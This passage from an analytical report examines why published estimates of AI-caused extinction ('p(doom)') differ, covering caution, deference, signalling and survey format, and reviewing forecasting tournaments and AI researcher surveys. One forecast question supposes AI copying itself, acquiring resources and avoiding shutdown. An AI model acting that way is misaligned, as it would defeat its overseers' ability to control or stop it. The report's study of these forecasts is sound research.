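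The examples probably mattered as well. Someone who feels that extinction must be less likely than death by lightning has to write a number above 300,000, and nothing in the percentage survey would have suggested that comparison. Because the institute added the examples when it changed the format, its results can't separate the two effects. Commenters under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggested separating them by showing one group the rare events as percentages and another group odds for common events, such as rolling a five with a die. If the examples are responsible, the first group should give tiny probabilities and the second should not.

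We do not know whether specialists would change their answers this much. One of the institute's employees, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in the tournament, because many of the experts already had views about extinction and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A commenter agreed but pointed out that a much smaller effect could still be very large. He imagined that answering in odds would lower superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and experts' by a factor of 10,000. The tournament's median estimates for extinction caused by AI were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts in the field. His hypothetical factors would reduce these to about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000, eliminating the well-known gap between the two groups.

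The form of a question affects specialists' answers too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, asked some questions in the form "how likely is this within 25 years?" and others in the form "in what year will the chance reach 50%?" The form affected the answers to every prediction question, although a person with consistent beliefs should give answers that fit together. Most of these questions were about when AI would master certain tasks, so the survey doesn't show how large the effect would be for extinction.

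Surveys that all ask for percentages can also get different results. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100. The median answer was about 15%, although the most common was about 1%. The college graduates surveyed by the institute had given 2%.

### Other people's opinions

A forecaster may think that the arguments alone point to a 50% chance of doom, notice that most informed people say about 5%, and conclude that she has probably missed something. If she then answers "15%", she is giving her own reasoning a weight of w, where

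50w + 5(1 − w) = 15, and therefore w ≈ 0.22.

Hinton's independent and all-things-considered figures follow this pattern.

Deference differs from the other explanations because someone who says 15% out of deference to others can believe that number. But a survey that averages her answer with theirs counts their opinions twice. Similarly, a newcomer who hears "20%" from five people may think they reached it independently, when four of them got the figure from the fifth.

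Some anecdotal evidence suggests that one person can shift a group's forecasts. *Is it so much to ask*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a forecaster called Linch, who thought one of his comments had arguably changed the community's estimates on the forecasting site Metaculus by about 10%. In the tournament, however, few participants changed their minds after months of debate. They may have put little weight on each other's opinions, or they may have already considered the opinions they respected before they arrived.

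Deference pulls a forecaster's stated probability towards the average estimate of the people she respects, whether that is higher or lower than her own. If she privately thinks 20% and her colleagues say 5%, she will probably report less than 20%, whereas caution or drift towards 50% would make her report more than 20%. Asking what she would say if she had never heard anyone else's estimate should bring her answer back to 20%.

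### Numbers for an audience

A p(doom) can also show which side someone is on. Someone whose friends all say at least 20% may feel disloyal saying 2%, and someone whose colleagues laugh at the subject may be just as reluctant to say 20%. This signalling pulls stated probabilities towards the group's norm.

Some results from the tournament hint at signalling. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One participant wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. The participants who were most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run questions, and disagreed mainly about outcomes that nobody could check for decades. Signalling would produce this pattern, since a forecaster who exaggerates about next year soon looks foolish.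 But people who sincerely disagree about the distant future could also agree about the next few years, and people may join a movement because they are already worried.

A survey at Harvard University shows that a stated probability can have several explanations. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, questioned the audience before and after a talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Afterwards, the 89 people who had answered both questionnaires gave a median probability of 70% that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment if its development continued unimpeded. The arguments may have convinced them. They may also have deferred to a speaker who knew more than they did, given the answer they thought he wanted, or come to the event because they were already alarmed. Comparing each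 person's answers before and after can rule out prior alarm as the reason for a change, but it can't distinguish conviction from politeness. Researchers with no connection to the book could ask again a few months later, when respondents should feel less need to be polite.

Some people want their number to change what governments do. This motive is close to the caution of a forecaster who treats her answer as a warning, but a person trying to influence governments doesn't need to have a range of probabilities in mind, and she has no reason to stop at the highest figure she finds plausible. Suppose she believes 20%, and 99 other people give answers that average 5%. If she answers 20%, the mean of all 100 answers is 5.15%. If she answers 100%, the mean is 5.95%, which is 0.8 points higher. If the organisers publish the median, she gains nothing by exaggerating, because any answer above the middle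 of the group has the same effect.

The wish to influence what others do can also lower a reported probability. An executive who thinks the probability of doom is 10% but fears regulation might say "1%" in public. Anonymity should weaken signalling, since respondents' friends will never see their answers, but it would not discourage someone who wants to move the published average. That person should stop distorting their answer only if they think nobody will act on the result.

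### Telling the explanations apart

The table compares these predictions with those of caution, here meaning the caution of someone who mainly fears understating the danger.

| Explanation | Effect on a low number | Effect on a high number | What should change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution about the outcome | Raises it | Raises it | Higher stakes, which should raise it further |
| Drift towards 50% | Raises it | Lowers it | An easier question; stakes should not matter |
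| "Fifty-fifty" for "no idea" | A few people jump to 50% | A few people drop to 50% | A printed scale of answers |
| Rounding | Moves it to a nearby round number, often upwards if it is tiny | Moves it to a nearby round number | A request for an exact figure |
| Answer format | Much higher in percentages than in odds, at least among the public | Unknown | A different format |
| Deference | Moves it towards the average of respected peers | The same | News that those peers think something else |
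| Signalling | Moves it towards what is normal in the group | The same | Anonymity or a different audience |
| Influencing policy | Raises or lowers it, depending on the policy | The same | A belief that nobody will use the answer |

The column for high numbers best separates caution from drift. In the dementia survey, high first answers tended to be too low, which fits drift better. But few groups of forecasters put AI doom above 50%, so the two explanations usually make the same prediction. Asking about survival instead of doom doesn't help, because a forecaster who drifts from 2% to 6.8% for doom would drift from 98% to 93.2% for survival.

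A better comparison is with an equally unlikely event that would be wonderful or unimportant. Drift should inflate the stated probability of that event too, but caution about disaster should not. The tournament's main results didn't include this comparison, but participants who gave high probabilities for AI disasters also tended to give high ones for disasters caused by engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Caution, drift and a generally gloomy view of the world would each produce that pattern.

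Sometimes even the high numbers can't separate the explanations. A maxmin forecaster facing a Brier score also leans towards 50%, reporting 20% if her range is 2% to 20% and 80% if it is 80% to 98%. Now take someone with single credences of 11% and 89%, the midpoints of those ranges, who gives her own reasoning a weight of 10/13 and 50% the remaining 3/13. She also reports

(10/13) × 11% + (3/13) × 50% = 20%

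and, by the same formula, 80%. One of them is protecting herself against an unknown probability, while the other doesn't trust her own reasoning, and their answers are identical.

This could explain part of Enke and Graeber's results. They rewarded estimates about the bags with a chance of winning $10, and the chance was one minus the Brier score. A participant who could narrow the answer down only to a range, and who followed maxmin, would have moved towards 50% to raise their worst-case chance of winning. But Enke and Graeber paid nothing for the stock-market forecasts, and unsure people still gave answers closer to 50%, so protecting a score can't be the whole explanation.

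An experimenter could tell the two forecasters apart by changing the reward. If he pays for improvement on a benchmark of 5%, the maxmin forecaster with a range of 2% to 20% switches from "20%" to "5%", while the forecaster who drifts has no reason to change her answer.

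## Do people who estimate AI risk show signs of reporting this way?

Some people who give a probability of AI doom have also explained how they arrived at it. Their explanations help show whether forecasters have a range in mind, and whether they think of the number as a belief or a warning. This evidence isn't conclusive, because someone may choose a high number out of caution without realising it.

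### Ranges, floors and quick guesses

In 2011, an interviewer asked Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, how likely badly built AI was to cause human extinction. For extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, Legg answered "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. His answer appears in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of such statements on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The answer is close to a credal range, and it doesn't indicate which figure he would have chosen if he could give only one.

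Leike's range of 10–90% is weaker evidence. The interviewer had just said he hadn't spent much time on his own p(doom) but guessed it was between 10% and 90%, and Leike replied that he would probably give the same range. Someone may give a range that wide because they haven't done the work that might lead them to settle on a number such as 30%, rather than because they have done it and found that the evidence doesn't support any single number.

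SFU's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart accompanying a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, shows a range for each person who gave one. The others may also have a range in mind but not have stated it. In the dementia survey, nearly half the respondents had no single probability, but few of them mentioned a range until an interviewer pressed them.

Other speakers give only a lower bound. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Someone whose estimate ranged from 12% to 60% could say the same, but if they wanted to report the alarming end of that range, "as much as 60%" would be a better choice.

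Some answers are quick guesses. In 2023, an interviewer asked Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, how likely AI was to kill her before 2100. She said about 20%, "off the top of my head".

A person's estimate can also change a great deal. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80% but had been about 20% two years earlier. A simpler explanation is that he changed his mind as AI progressed rapidly, though he could have had one very wide range throughout and reported first its low end and then its high end.

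Bengio, whose estimate was about 20%, said in 2023 that he kept asking people to convince him not to worry, because he would be much happier, and that nobody had managed it. People don't usually talk this way about a safety margin they added on purpose, although fear can still partly shape a sincere belief.

### Hinton's two figures

When an interviewer asked Hinton in March 2023 how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, he answered "somewhere between, um, naught percent and 100 percent" and laughed. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* records that he then called that outcome "not inconceivable" and declined to go further.

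In 2024 he explained why he had two figures. His own view was that the risk was "more than 50%", but he didn't say so because other people thought it was lower. The 10–20% figure took into account the opinions of everybody he knew.

The number Hinton prefers to give in public is therefore at least 30 percentage points below his own judgement. If he had meant it as a warning, he would have had good reason to give the higher number. His explanation fits deference best, because he says a plausible estimate should include other people's opinions. A scientist who fears raising a false alarm might also prefer the lower number when his colleagues are less worried, and Hinton's remark that he doesn't say "more than 50%" leaves that explanation possible.

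Listeners usually hear only one of the two. In September 2026, Axios reported Hinton's estimate as 10–20%, with no mention of the higher figure.

### Saying 50% when every scenario ends badly

In the forum post *Are we misreporting p(doom)s?*, the writer usually gives a p(doom) of 50%, even though they cannot imagine any convincing future in which AI development continues and things turn out well. The 50% allows for everything the writer doesn't know or hasn't considered. The post compares this to a weather forecast made ten days ahead, which might give a 100% chance of rain and still be wrong half the time.

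Let w be the chance that the writer's reasoning is right, in which case doom is certain, and let q be the chance of doom if the reasoning is wrong. The probability of doom is then

w + (1 − w)q.

If w is 50%, the answer is 50% only if q is zero, meaning that every possibility the writer has overlooked ends well. If q is 20%, the answer is 60%, and if q is 50%, it is 75%.

The writer worries that people will take "50%" to mean that things work out half the time. But if a forecaster's "100% chance of rain" came true only half the time, she should announce 50%, and her audience should then expect rain half the time. If the writer's 50% does not mean this, it isn't an ordinary probability. When a reader suggested the term "Knightian uncertainty", which economists use for uncertainty that can't be expressed as a probability, the writer replied that this was exactly it.

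The number therefore resembles the "fifty-fifty" that survey respondents give when they mean "no idea". The writer also lowered it from 100% to 50% because they were uncertain, whereas someone reporting the pessimistic end of a range would have stayed near 100%.

Similarly, Axios suggests that researchers in AI labs sometimes use a much lower p(doom), 10%, as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. This is a journalist's interpretation, and the article gives no example of a researcher doing so. If it is correct, one person's "10%" and another's "50%" could both mean "I don't know".

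### Alarm without a high number

Many people who worry about AI think that a small chance of extinction is enough to justify drastic action. Yudkowsky and Soares write on their website that even a 5% chance of killing everyone is an obvious cause for extreme alarm, and far more than is needed to justify shutting down the field.

On this argument, a precaution can be justified even when catastrophe is unlikely. If a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as taking a precaution that would certainly prevent it, the precaution is worth taking whenever the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1%. A forecaster who accepts this reasoning and believes the probability is 5% can report 5% and still demand the precaution. She doesn't need to say 20% to justify her own decision, though she might still exaggerate to persuade people who don't accept the reasoning.

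In 2001, Yudkowsky distinguished two kinds of caution using the example of a toll bridge. Someone cautiously estimating the bridge's revenue assumes that half as many people will drive over it as expected, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as many, most of them in heavy trucks. The builders can use both figures for planning without changing how many drivers they expect. A "conservative" p(doom) could similarly be low or high, depending on its intended use.

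Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, seems to treat his number as a claim about the evidence. In 2023 he put doom at 70% and said that anyone who put it below, say, 20% was very unreasonable. By this report's definition, his credal range might start at about 20%. But he may only have meant that other people could reasonably weigh the evidence differently, while his own credence was 70%.

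### Doubts about having a number at all

Yudkowsky dislikes p(doom). In 2008 he advised that people usually shouldn't produce a probability by a method that involves no numbers, and he has since warned that forcing intuitions into probabilities may distort them. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

On their website, he and Soares add that a single probability doesn't show what the speaker assumes about society's response. Suppose one person thinks the chance of doom is 90% if companies continue and 10% if governments stop them, and considers the two equally likely. Another thinks the chance is 50% whatever governments do. Both will say "50%", but only the first has a reason to campaign for a halt. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that listeners who take high numbers to mean that nobody can prevent disaster will stop trying to prevent it.

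The site also rejects Hinton's claim that Yudkowsky is 99.999% sure of doom, because that would be "an insane degree of confidence". So Yudkowsky is willing to rule out some numbers, though he objects to choosing one.

Others who work on AI risk defend giving numerical estimates because stating several probabilities lets people check whether their beliefs are consistent. Some also find it odd that Yudkowsky, who has such strong opinions about AI takeover, objects to giving an overall estimate. But if he is right that people's intuitions aren't numerical, people may form a number only when asked for one. It would then make no sense to ask which point in an existing range they chose.

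The same doubt applies to expert surveys. Some critics argue that most machine-learning researchers have no settled probability of an AI catastrophe. In the critics' view, these researchers distrust abstract arguments that lack direct evidence, and they don't normally consider extinction. They will give a number when surveyed, but it plays no part in their thinking before or afterwards.

The critics can point to a mismatch between what researchers answered and how they behaved. In a 2022 survey, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI, yet few in the field seemed alarmed. But a researcher might believe the 10% and stay in her job because she thinks leaving would change nothing, or she might be waiting for someone else to speak first. The mismatch is harder to explain if respondents chose high numbers as a warning, because people who want to warn others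 don't usually do it only in an anonymous survey.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the most detailed account of why forecasters differ. In April and May 2023, after the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, they ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

They chose 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 concerned participants whom they expected to give more than 10%. Most of this second group came through Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that left the world with fewer than a million people or an economy below $1 trillion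 a year for at least a million years.

Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other side's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
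| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Lowest and highest at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously since the release of GPT-4. Some sceptics raised their forecasts and others lowered them. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why their forecasts remained so far apart.

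The caution hypothesis predicts roughly this result if people share a range of probabilities but report different ends of it, since they could learn everything the others know without changing their answers. But people who simply find different arguments convincing could also produce this result. The participants' other forecasts help distinguish these explanations.

| Event | Sceptics' median | Concerned median |
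|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI causes one of several very bad outcomes before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| The same, between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| The same, between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| The same, at any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The "very bad outcomes" were extinction, the loss of half the population, and a steep fall in human well-being. The two groups nearly agreed on the probability of such outcomes over a thousand years. If sceptics generally reported the low end of their range, their estimates for later centuries should have been low too, but they were much higher. The two groups seem to disagree about timing. The median sceptic thought that AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant thought this would happen in 2045.

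The groups also disagreed about events they would live to see. One question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. A defender of the caution hypothesis could discount the forecasts about the year 2500, because they can't warn anybody or embarrass the forecaster and so give people no reason to be cautious. But a forecaster who shades her answer about 2030 will soon look foolish, so this gap is probably a real difference in belief.

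Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that learning the answer to the METR question would close only about 5% of a typical pair's disagreement about catastrophe. The concerned participants would be slightly less worried if the dangerous abilities had not appeared by 2030. Sceptics would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, to about 1%, if the abilities did appear, but they did not expect that.

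### Theory and the burden of proof

The groups differed most clearly in how far they trusted theoretical arguments. Participants said how their forecasts would change if, by 2030, researchers had found a theoretical solution to the problem of giving AI safe goals, and most people who had studied it carefully agreed it should work. The median concerned participant said this would lower the risk from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic would not have changed their forecast. Sceptics wanted to see evidence of dangerous AI in practice, and many said that arguments with several logical steps had a poor record of predicting the future.

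Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it extraordinary that AI would wipe out a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned participants thought it more surprising that humans would survive alongside something more intelligent than themselves, given how many large animals disappeared after humans arrived.

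One concerned participant, under the alias Teshi, described how these starting points lead to different calculations. Sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, and multiply their probabilities. Concerned forecasters list the things that must go right for humanity to survive. Suppose each list has four steps, and a forecaster gives each step a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The sceptics' method gives a probability of doom of

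0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 6%.

The other method gives a 6% chance of survival, which means a 94% chance of doom. The forecaster is equally unsure about every step in both calculations.

This comes closer to the caution hypothesis than anything else in the study. Someone who finds both calculations plausible might have a range of 6% to 94%, and could choose which end to report based on who she thinks has the burden of proof. The participants, however, defended their starting points as the better guide to what will happen, not as a way to avoid the worse mistake.

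The sceptics were also concerned about AI. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as they would to a 25% chance, because either was far too high. These two sceptics could recommend caution without raising their forecasts.

The study has limits. Its 22 participants were included because they disagreed strongly, and many called their forecasts speculative. Some answers also changed when participants had more time to think. After about ten minutes, concerned participants treated two deadly AI incidents by 2030, the second worse than the first, as one of the strongest signs of danger. After about an hour, the median participant said such incidents would lower their forecast of catastrophe to 17%, perhaps because governments would respond. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

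### Has anyone measured caution and p(doom) together?

No published study appears to have measured ambiguity aversion or attitude to risk alongside p(doom), so the caution hypothesis remains untested among AI forecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues left personality to future research. They noticed that sceptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, which might mean sceptics were more conscientious, but they did not test how participants felt about unknown probabilities.

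*Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed what optimists and pessimists said about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast. It concluded that they disagree mainly about causes and predictions, and much less about moral values. But people in public debates rarely explain why they said 20% rather than 10%. If caution affects that choice, an analysis of their arguments could easily miss it.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and compared their views on AI risk with how soon they wanted general AI to arrive and how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety research. Familiarity can help explain why experts' beliefs differ, but it does not show whether experts with the same beliefs would report different numbers.

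Kestin and Soares came closer to testing this by asking people how confident they were in their estimates. Before a talk at Harvard, their 89 respondents gave a median estimate in the 40–60% band and an average confidence rating of 2.7 on a 1–5 scale. Many were evidently unsure of their number. But the hypothesis also depends on how people react to being uncertain, which a confidence rating doesn't measure.

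## How much could caution distort comparisons between forecasters and surveys?

Caution can move a person's stated probability only within the range compatible with her beliefs, so it can explain only a limited gap between two published numbers. Some well-known gaps are larger than caution could plausibly produce, but others are small enough that a modest difference in caution would account for them.

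### From one person's range to a group's average

A person who treats her answer as a warning and has a range from l to u reports

r = αu + (1 − α)l = l + α(u − l).

Whatever a forecaster's attitude, the number she reports stays between l and u, the ends of her range. Two people who share a range can differ by a factor of at most u/l, which is ten for a range of 2% to 20%. They differ by that much only if one ignores the top of the range and the other ignores the bottom. With pessimism weights of 0.25 and 0.75, they would report 6.5% and 15.5%, a factor of about 2.4.

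A scientist who fears raising a false alarm puts weight 1 − α on the upper end. To compare numbers, we only need to know how much weight each person puts on the upper end, not which fear led them to choose it.

In a group, the average report is the average lower end plus the average of α times the width of the range. If α is unrelated to width, the average of that product is simply average α times average width. Two groups of people who treat their answers as warnings, and who have the same ranges, then differ by

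(gap in average α) × (average width).

Suppose everyone's range is 2% to 20%, and the average α is 0.4 in one group and 0.7 in the other. The groups then report averages of 9.2% and 14.6%, a difference of 0.3 × 18 = 5.4 percentage points. A journalist could write that the second group is almost 60% more worried than the first, though they agree about the evidence.

A gap of 0.3 is a generous assumption. In the Greensboro pollution survey, groups of shoppers differed by at most about that much in the weight they put on the more alarming study, mostly because they had read the two figures in a different order. Superforecasters and AI researchers may differ more than shoppers at one mall, because people choose those roles and the roles reward different habits, but nobody has measured by how much.

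The formula needs a correction if the people with the widest ranges are also the most cautious. In a group of two, one person might have a range 8 points wide and a pessimism weight of 0.5, and the other a range 28 points wide and a weight of 0.9. The averages are 18 points and 0.7, so the formula puts their average report 12.6 points above their average lower end. The true figure is 14.6 points, because the more cautious person has the wider range. If they swapped pessimism weights, the true figure would be 10.6 points.

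### When more doubt looks like more alarm

Suppose the forecaster with a range of 2% to 20% reads a new argument for danger and a new objection to it, and can't decide between them. Her range widens to 1% to 40%. With α = 0.75 her answer was 15.5%, and it is now

0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 1% = 30.25%.

Her number has nearly doubled, yet she is less sure than before and now takes seriously a probability she used to consider too low. An observer would probably conclude instead that the argument had convinced her.

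Only part of this increase comes from caution. Her report can also be written as

midpoint of the range + (α − ½) × width of the range.

The midpoint's rise from 11% to 20.5% accounts for 9.5 of the 14.75 points. The other 5.25 points are her lean of 0.25 multiplied by the 21 points of extra width. Someone with no lean would still have raised their answer from 11% to 20.5%. For this change in the range, only someone with α below about 0.05 would have lowered theirs.

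The reason is that a low range has little room to widen downwards. In a range of 2% to 20%, the bottom can fall by at most two percentage points, while the top can rise by eighty. The two directions are more equal on a scale of odds, so a forecaster who used the geometric mean of the odds would have moved only from 6.7% to 7.6%.

Clearer evidence can instead lower the forecaster's answer. If she later narrows her range from 1–40% to 10–25%, her answer drops from 30.25% to 21.25%. A survey would record her as less worried, even though she has rejected every figure below 10%, including the ones that sceptics of AI risk defend.

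### What the mean and the median each do

When everyone in a group has the same range, the median answer comes from the person with the median α, so a minority of very cautious people has no effect on it. Suppose 100 people all have a range of 2% to 20%. If 80 of them answer 11% and the other 20 answer 20%, the median is 11% and the mean is 12.8%.

The median is less reliable in a divided group. Suppose 49 people report 2%, the bottom of the same range, and 51 report 20%, the top. The median is 20%. If two of the 51 switch to 2%, the median falls to 2%, while the mean falls only from about 11.2% to 10.8%. Rounding makes such jumps more likely.

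If people answer questions about AI as the shoppers in Greensboro did, with a minority of extreme answers moving the mean, caution should distort means more than medians. The best-known comparisons between forecasters use medians, which is somewhat reassuring.

### Superforecasters and AI experts

The Forecasting Research Institute has compared these two groups at least twice. One comparison came from a tournament that ran from June to October 2022, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Participants gave probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by certain dates. In spring 2026, the institute asked a panel for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, reports the results.

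| Event | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 (asked in 2022) | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 (asked in 2022) | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 (asked in 2022) | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| 10% of people killed by 2030 (asked in 2026) | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3 |
| 10% of people killed by 2050 (asked in 2026) | 0.88% | 2% | 2.3 |
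| 10% of people killed by 2100 (asked in 2026) | 2.4% | 5% | 2.1 |

Could the two groups have the same range and differ only in caution? Let s and e be the superforecasters' and the experts' medians. If both groups have a range that starts at l, the ratio of their weights on the upper end is

(s − l) / (e − l).

This ratio is largest when l is zero, where it equals s/e. So for extinction by 2100, the median expert must put at least 7.9 times as much weight on the upper end as the median superforecaster does. Since no weight can exceed 1, the superforecaster's weight can be at most 0.13.

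Even that requires the median expert to put all her weight on the top of the range. If she instead gives it a weight of 0.75, the shared range could be 0% to 4%, and the superforecaster's weight would have to be just under 0.1. The gap between their weights would then be about 0.65, more than twice the generous 0.3.

A wider shared range reduces the gap between the weights. With a range of 0% to 20%, the expert's weight is 0.15 and the superforecaster's is 0.02, a difference of only 0.13. But the expert's number is then also near the reassuring end of the range, so it is hard to describe as a warning.

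In the most plausible version of the hypothesis, both groups are averse to ambiguity but fear opposite mistakes. Experts may feel responsible for warning the public about their own field, while superforecasters, who built their reputations on accuracy, may fear raising a false alarm. If both groups had a range of 0% to 3.4% and a pessimism weight of 0.89, the experts would report 3% and the superforecasters 0.38%. The surveys of pollution and dementia give no evidence that typical people are that averse to ambiguity.

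The earlier deadlines also count against this explanation. The same participants would need weights that differ by a factor of at least 37 for 2050 and 200 for 2030. Superforecasters might worry more about a false alarm when they will have to answer for it soon, but a forecaster who said "0.02% by 2030" would have nothing to be embarrassed about in 2030, when almost everyone would have expected humanity to survive. A disagreement about timing explains the pattern more simply. If superforecasters expect dangerous AI to arrive later, the ratio between the groups' probabilities should shrink as the deadline moves further away.

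Caution could still explain part of the gap for 2100. If typical ranges were four points wide and the groups' weights differed by 0.3, caution would account for 1.2 of the 2.6 points, and differences in belief would have to account for the rest.

Caution can't explain much of the disagreement among the superforecasters themselves. Excluding those who answered zero, the highest of the 88 superforecasters' estimates for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. If they all chose their answers from the same range of reasonable probabilities, the top of that range would have to be at least that many times the bottom, and few forecasters could regard both ends as reasonable. Some of the spread may reflect people's difficulty in expressing tiny chances as percentages.

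By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. If experts had inflated every probability they gave, they would probably have done worse. Any inflation is more likely to be limited to questions about disaster, where a warning might do some good.

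The gap in 2026 is easier to attribute to caution. Suppose both groups have a range of 0% to 8.3% for the catastrophe by 2100. The median expert's answer of 5% implies a weight of 0.6 on the upper end, and the median superforecaster's 2.4% implies 0.29. If the experts' weight is also 0.6 for the earlier deadlines, the superforecasters' would have to be 0.26 for 2050 and 0.2 for 2030. The groups' weights differ by 0.3 to 0.4, slightly more than the largest difference in Greensboro. The groups could hold the same beliefs and differ only in caution, but it would be a coincidence if differences in knowledge explained none of the gap.

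The gap for 2100 is about 2.6 percentage points in both surveys, but the higher estimate is 7.9 times the lower in one and 2.1 times in the other. This difference in ratios doesn't show that the groups have moved closer together, because the institute asked about different events and the participants may have been different.

Both the optimists and the pessimists on the institute's 2026 panel roughly doubled their estimates when told to assume rapid progress in AI, Insider.gr reports. This result fits a shared range and a real disagreement equally well. Doubling both ends of a shared range would double everyone's report, whatever their α, but forecasters who believe 1% and 10% could also both decide that rapid progress makes disaster twice as likely.

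### AI researchers from 2016 to 2024

Comparing rounds of the same survey avoids some of these difficulties because the questions change less. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has four times surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes that year's questions as nearly identical to the earlier ones.

The respondent numbers below come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The medians for 2016 and 2022, from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, are for the probability that advanced AI's long-run effect would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The medians for 2023 and 2024 are for the probability of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The last column shows when researchers expected an even chance of machines doing every task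 better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Respondents | Median probability of the worst outcome | Even chance of machines outperforming people at every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Kestin and Soares note that the mean for the same question was 16.2% in 2023. The median doubled, while the mean rose by only 2.1 percentage points.

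The doubling is less dramatic than it looks. Across three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 people gave a probability of at least 10%. If about fifteen of them had answered slightly lower, the combined median would have been below 10%, and it could have been much closer to 5% because so many people answer in round numbers. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, already gave a probability of at least 10% to an outcome as bad as extinction.

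A small change in attitude could have produced the rise in the mean. If the average range was 20 points wide, about the width of a typical range in the dementia survey, average α (the weight on the upper end) would have had to rise by only 0.1. The rise in the median would have required a larger change. If respondents shared a range of 2% to 20%, median answers of 5% and 10% would imply α values of 0.17 and 0.44, a rise of nearly 0.3 in little more than a year.

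It is hard to say why researchers would have become so much more cautious between October 2023 and December 2024. They might have started using the survey to warn politicians, but the most prominent public warning came earlier. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* recounts that in May 2023 many leading AI scientists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If that had changed how researchers answered, the median should have risen between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but it stayed at 5%.

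Researchers may instead have become less sure. With α at one half, the mean would rise by 2.1 points if the upper ends of their ranges rose by an average of 4.2 points and the lower ends stayed the same. This would be a real change in belief, since they would be taking higher probabilities seriously, but it wouldn't mean that they now expected disaster.

They also expected powerful AI sooner, which is a simple reason to consider it more dangerous. Yet the expected date moved by twelve years between 2022 and 2023, when the median risk didn't change, and by only five years before the median doubled. This is another sign that small changes in opinion don't move the median until enough people switch from one round number to the next.

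The respondents had also changed. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses for the 2024 survey and received 2,052 responses, or about 10%, Portfolio reports. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey drew on. A slightly more worried group of respondents could have raised the mean by two points without anyone changing their mind. Because several explanations could each account for a rise this small, it is not evidence for any one of them.

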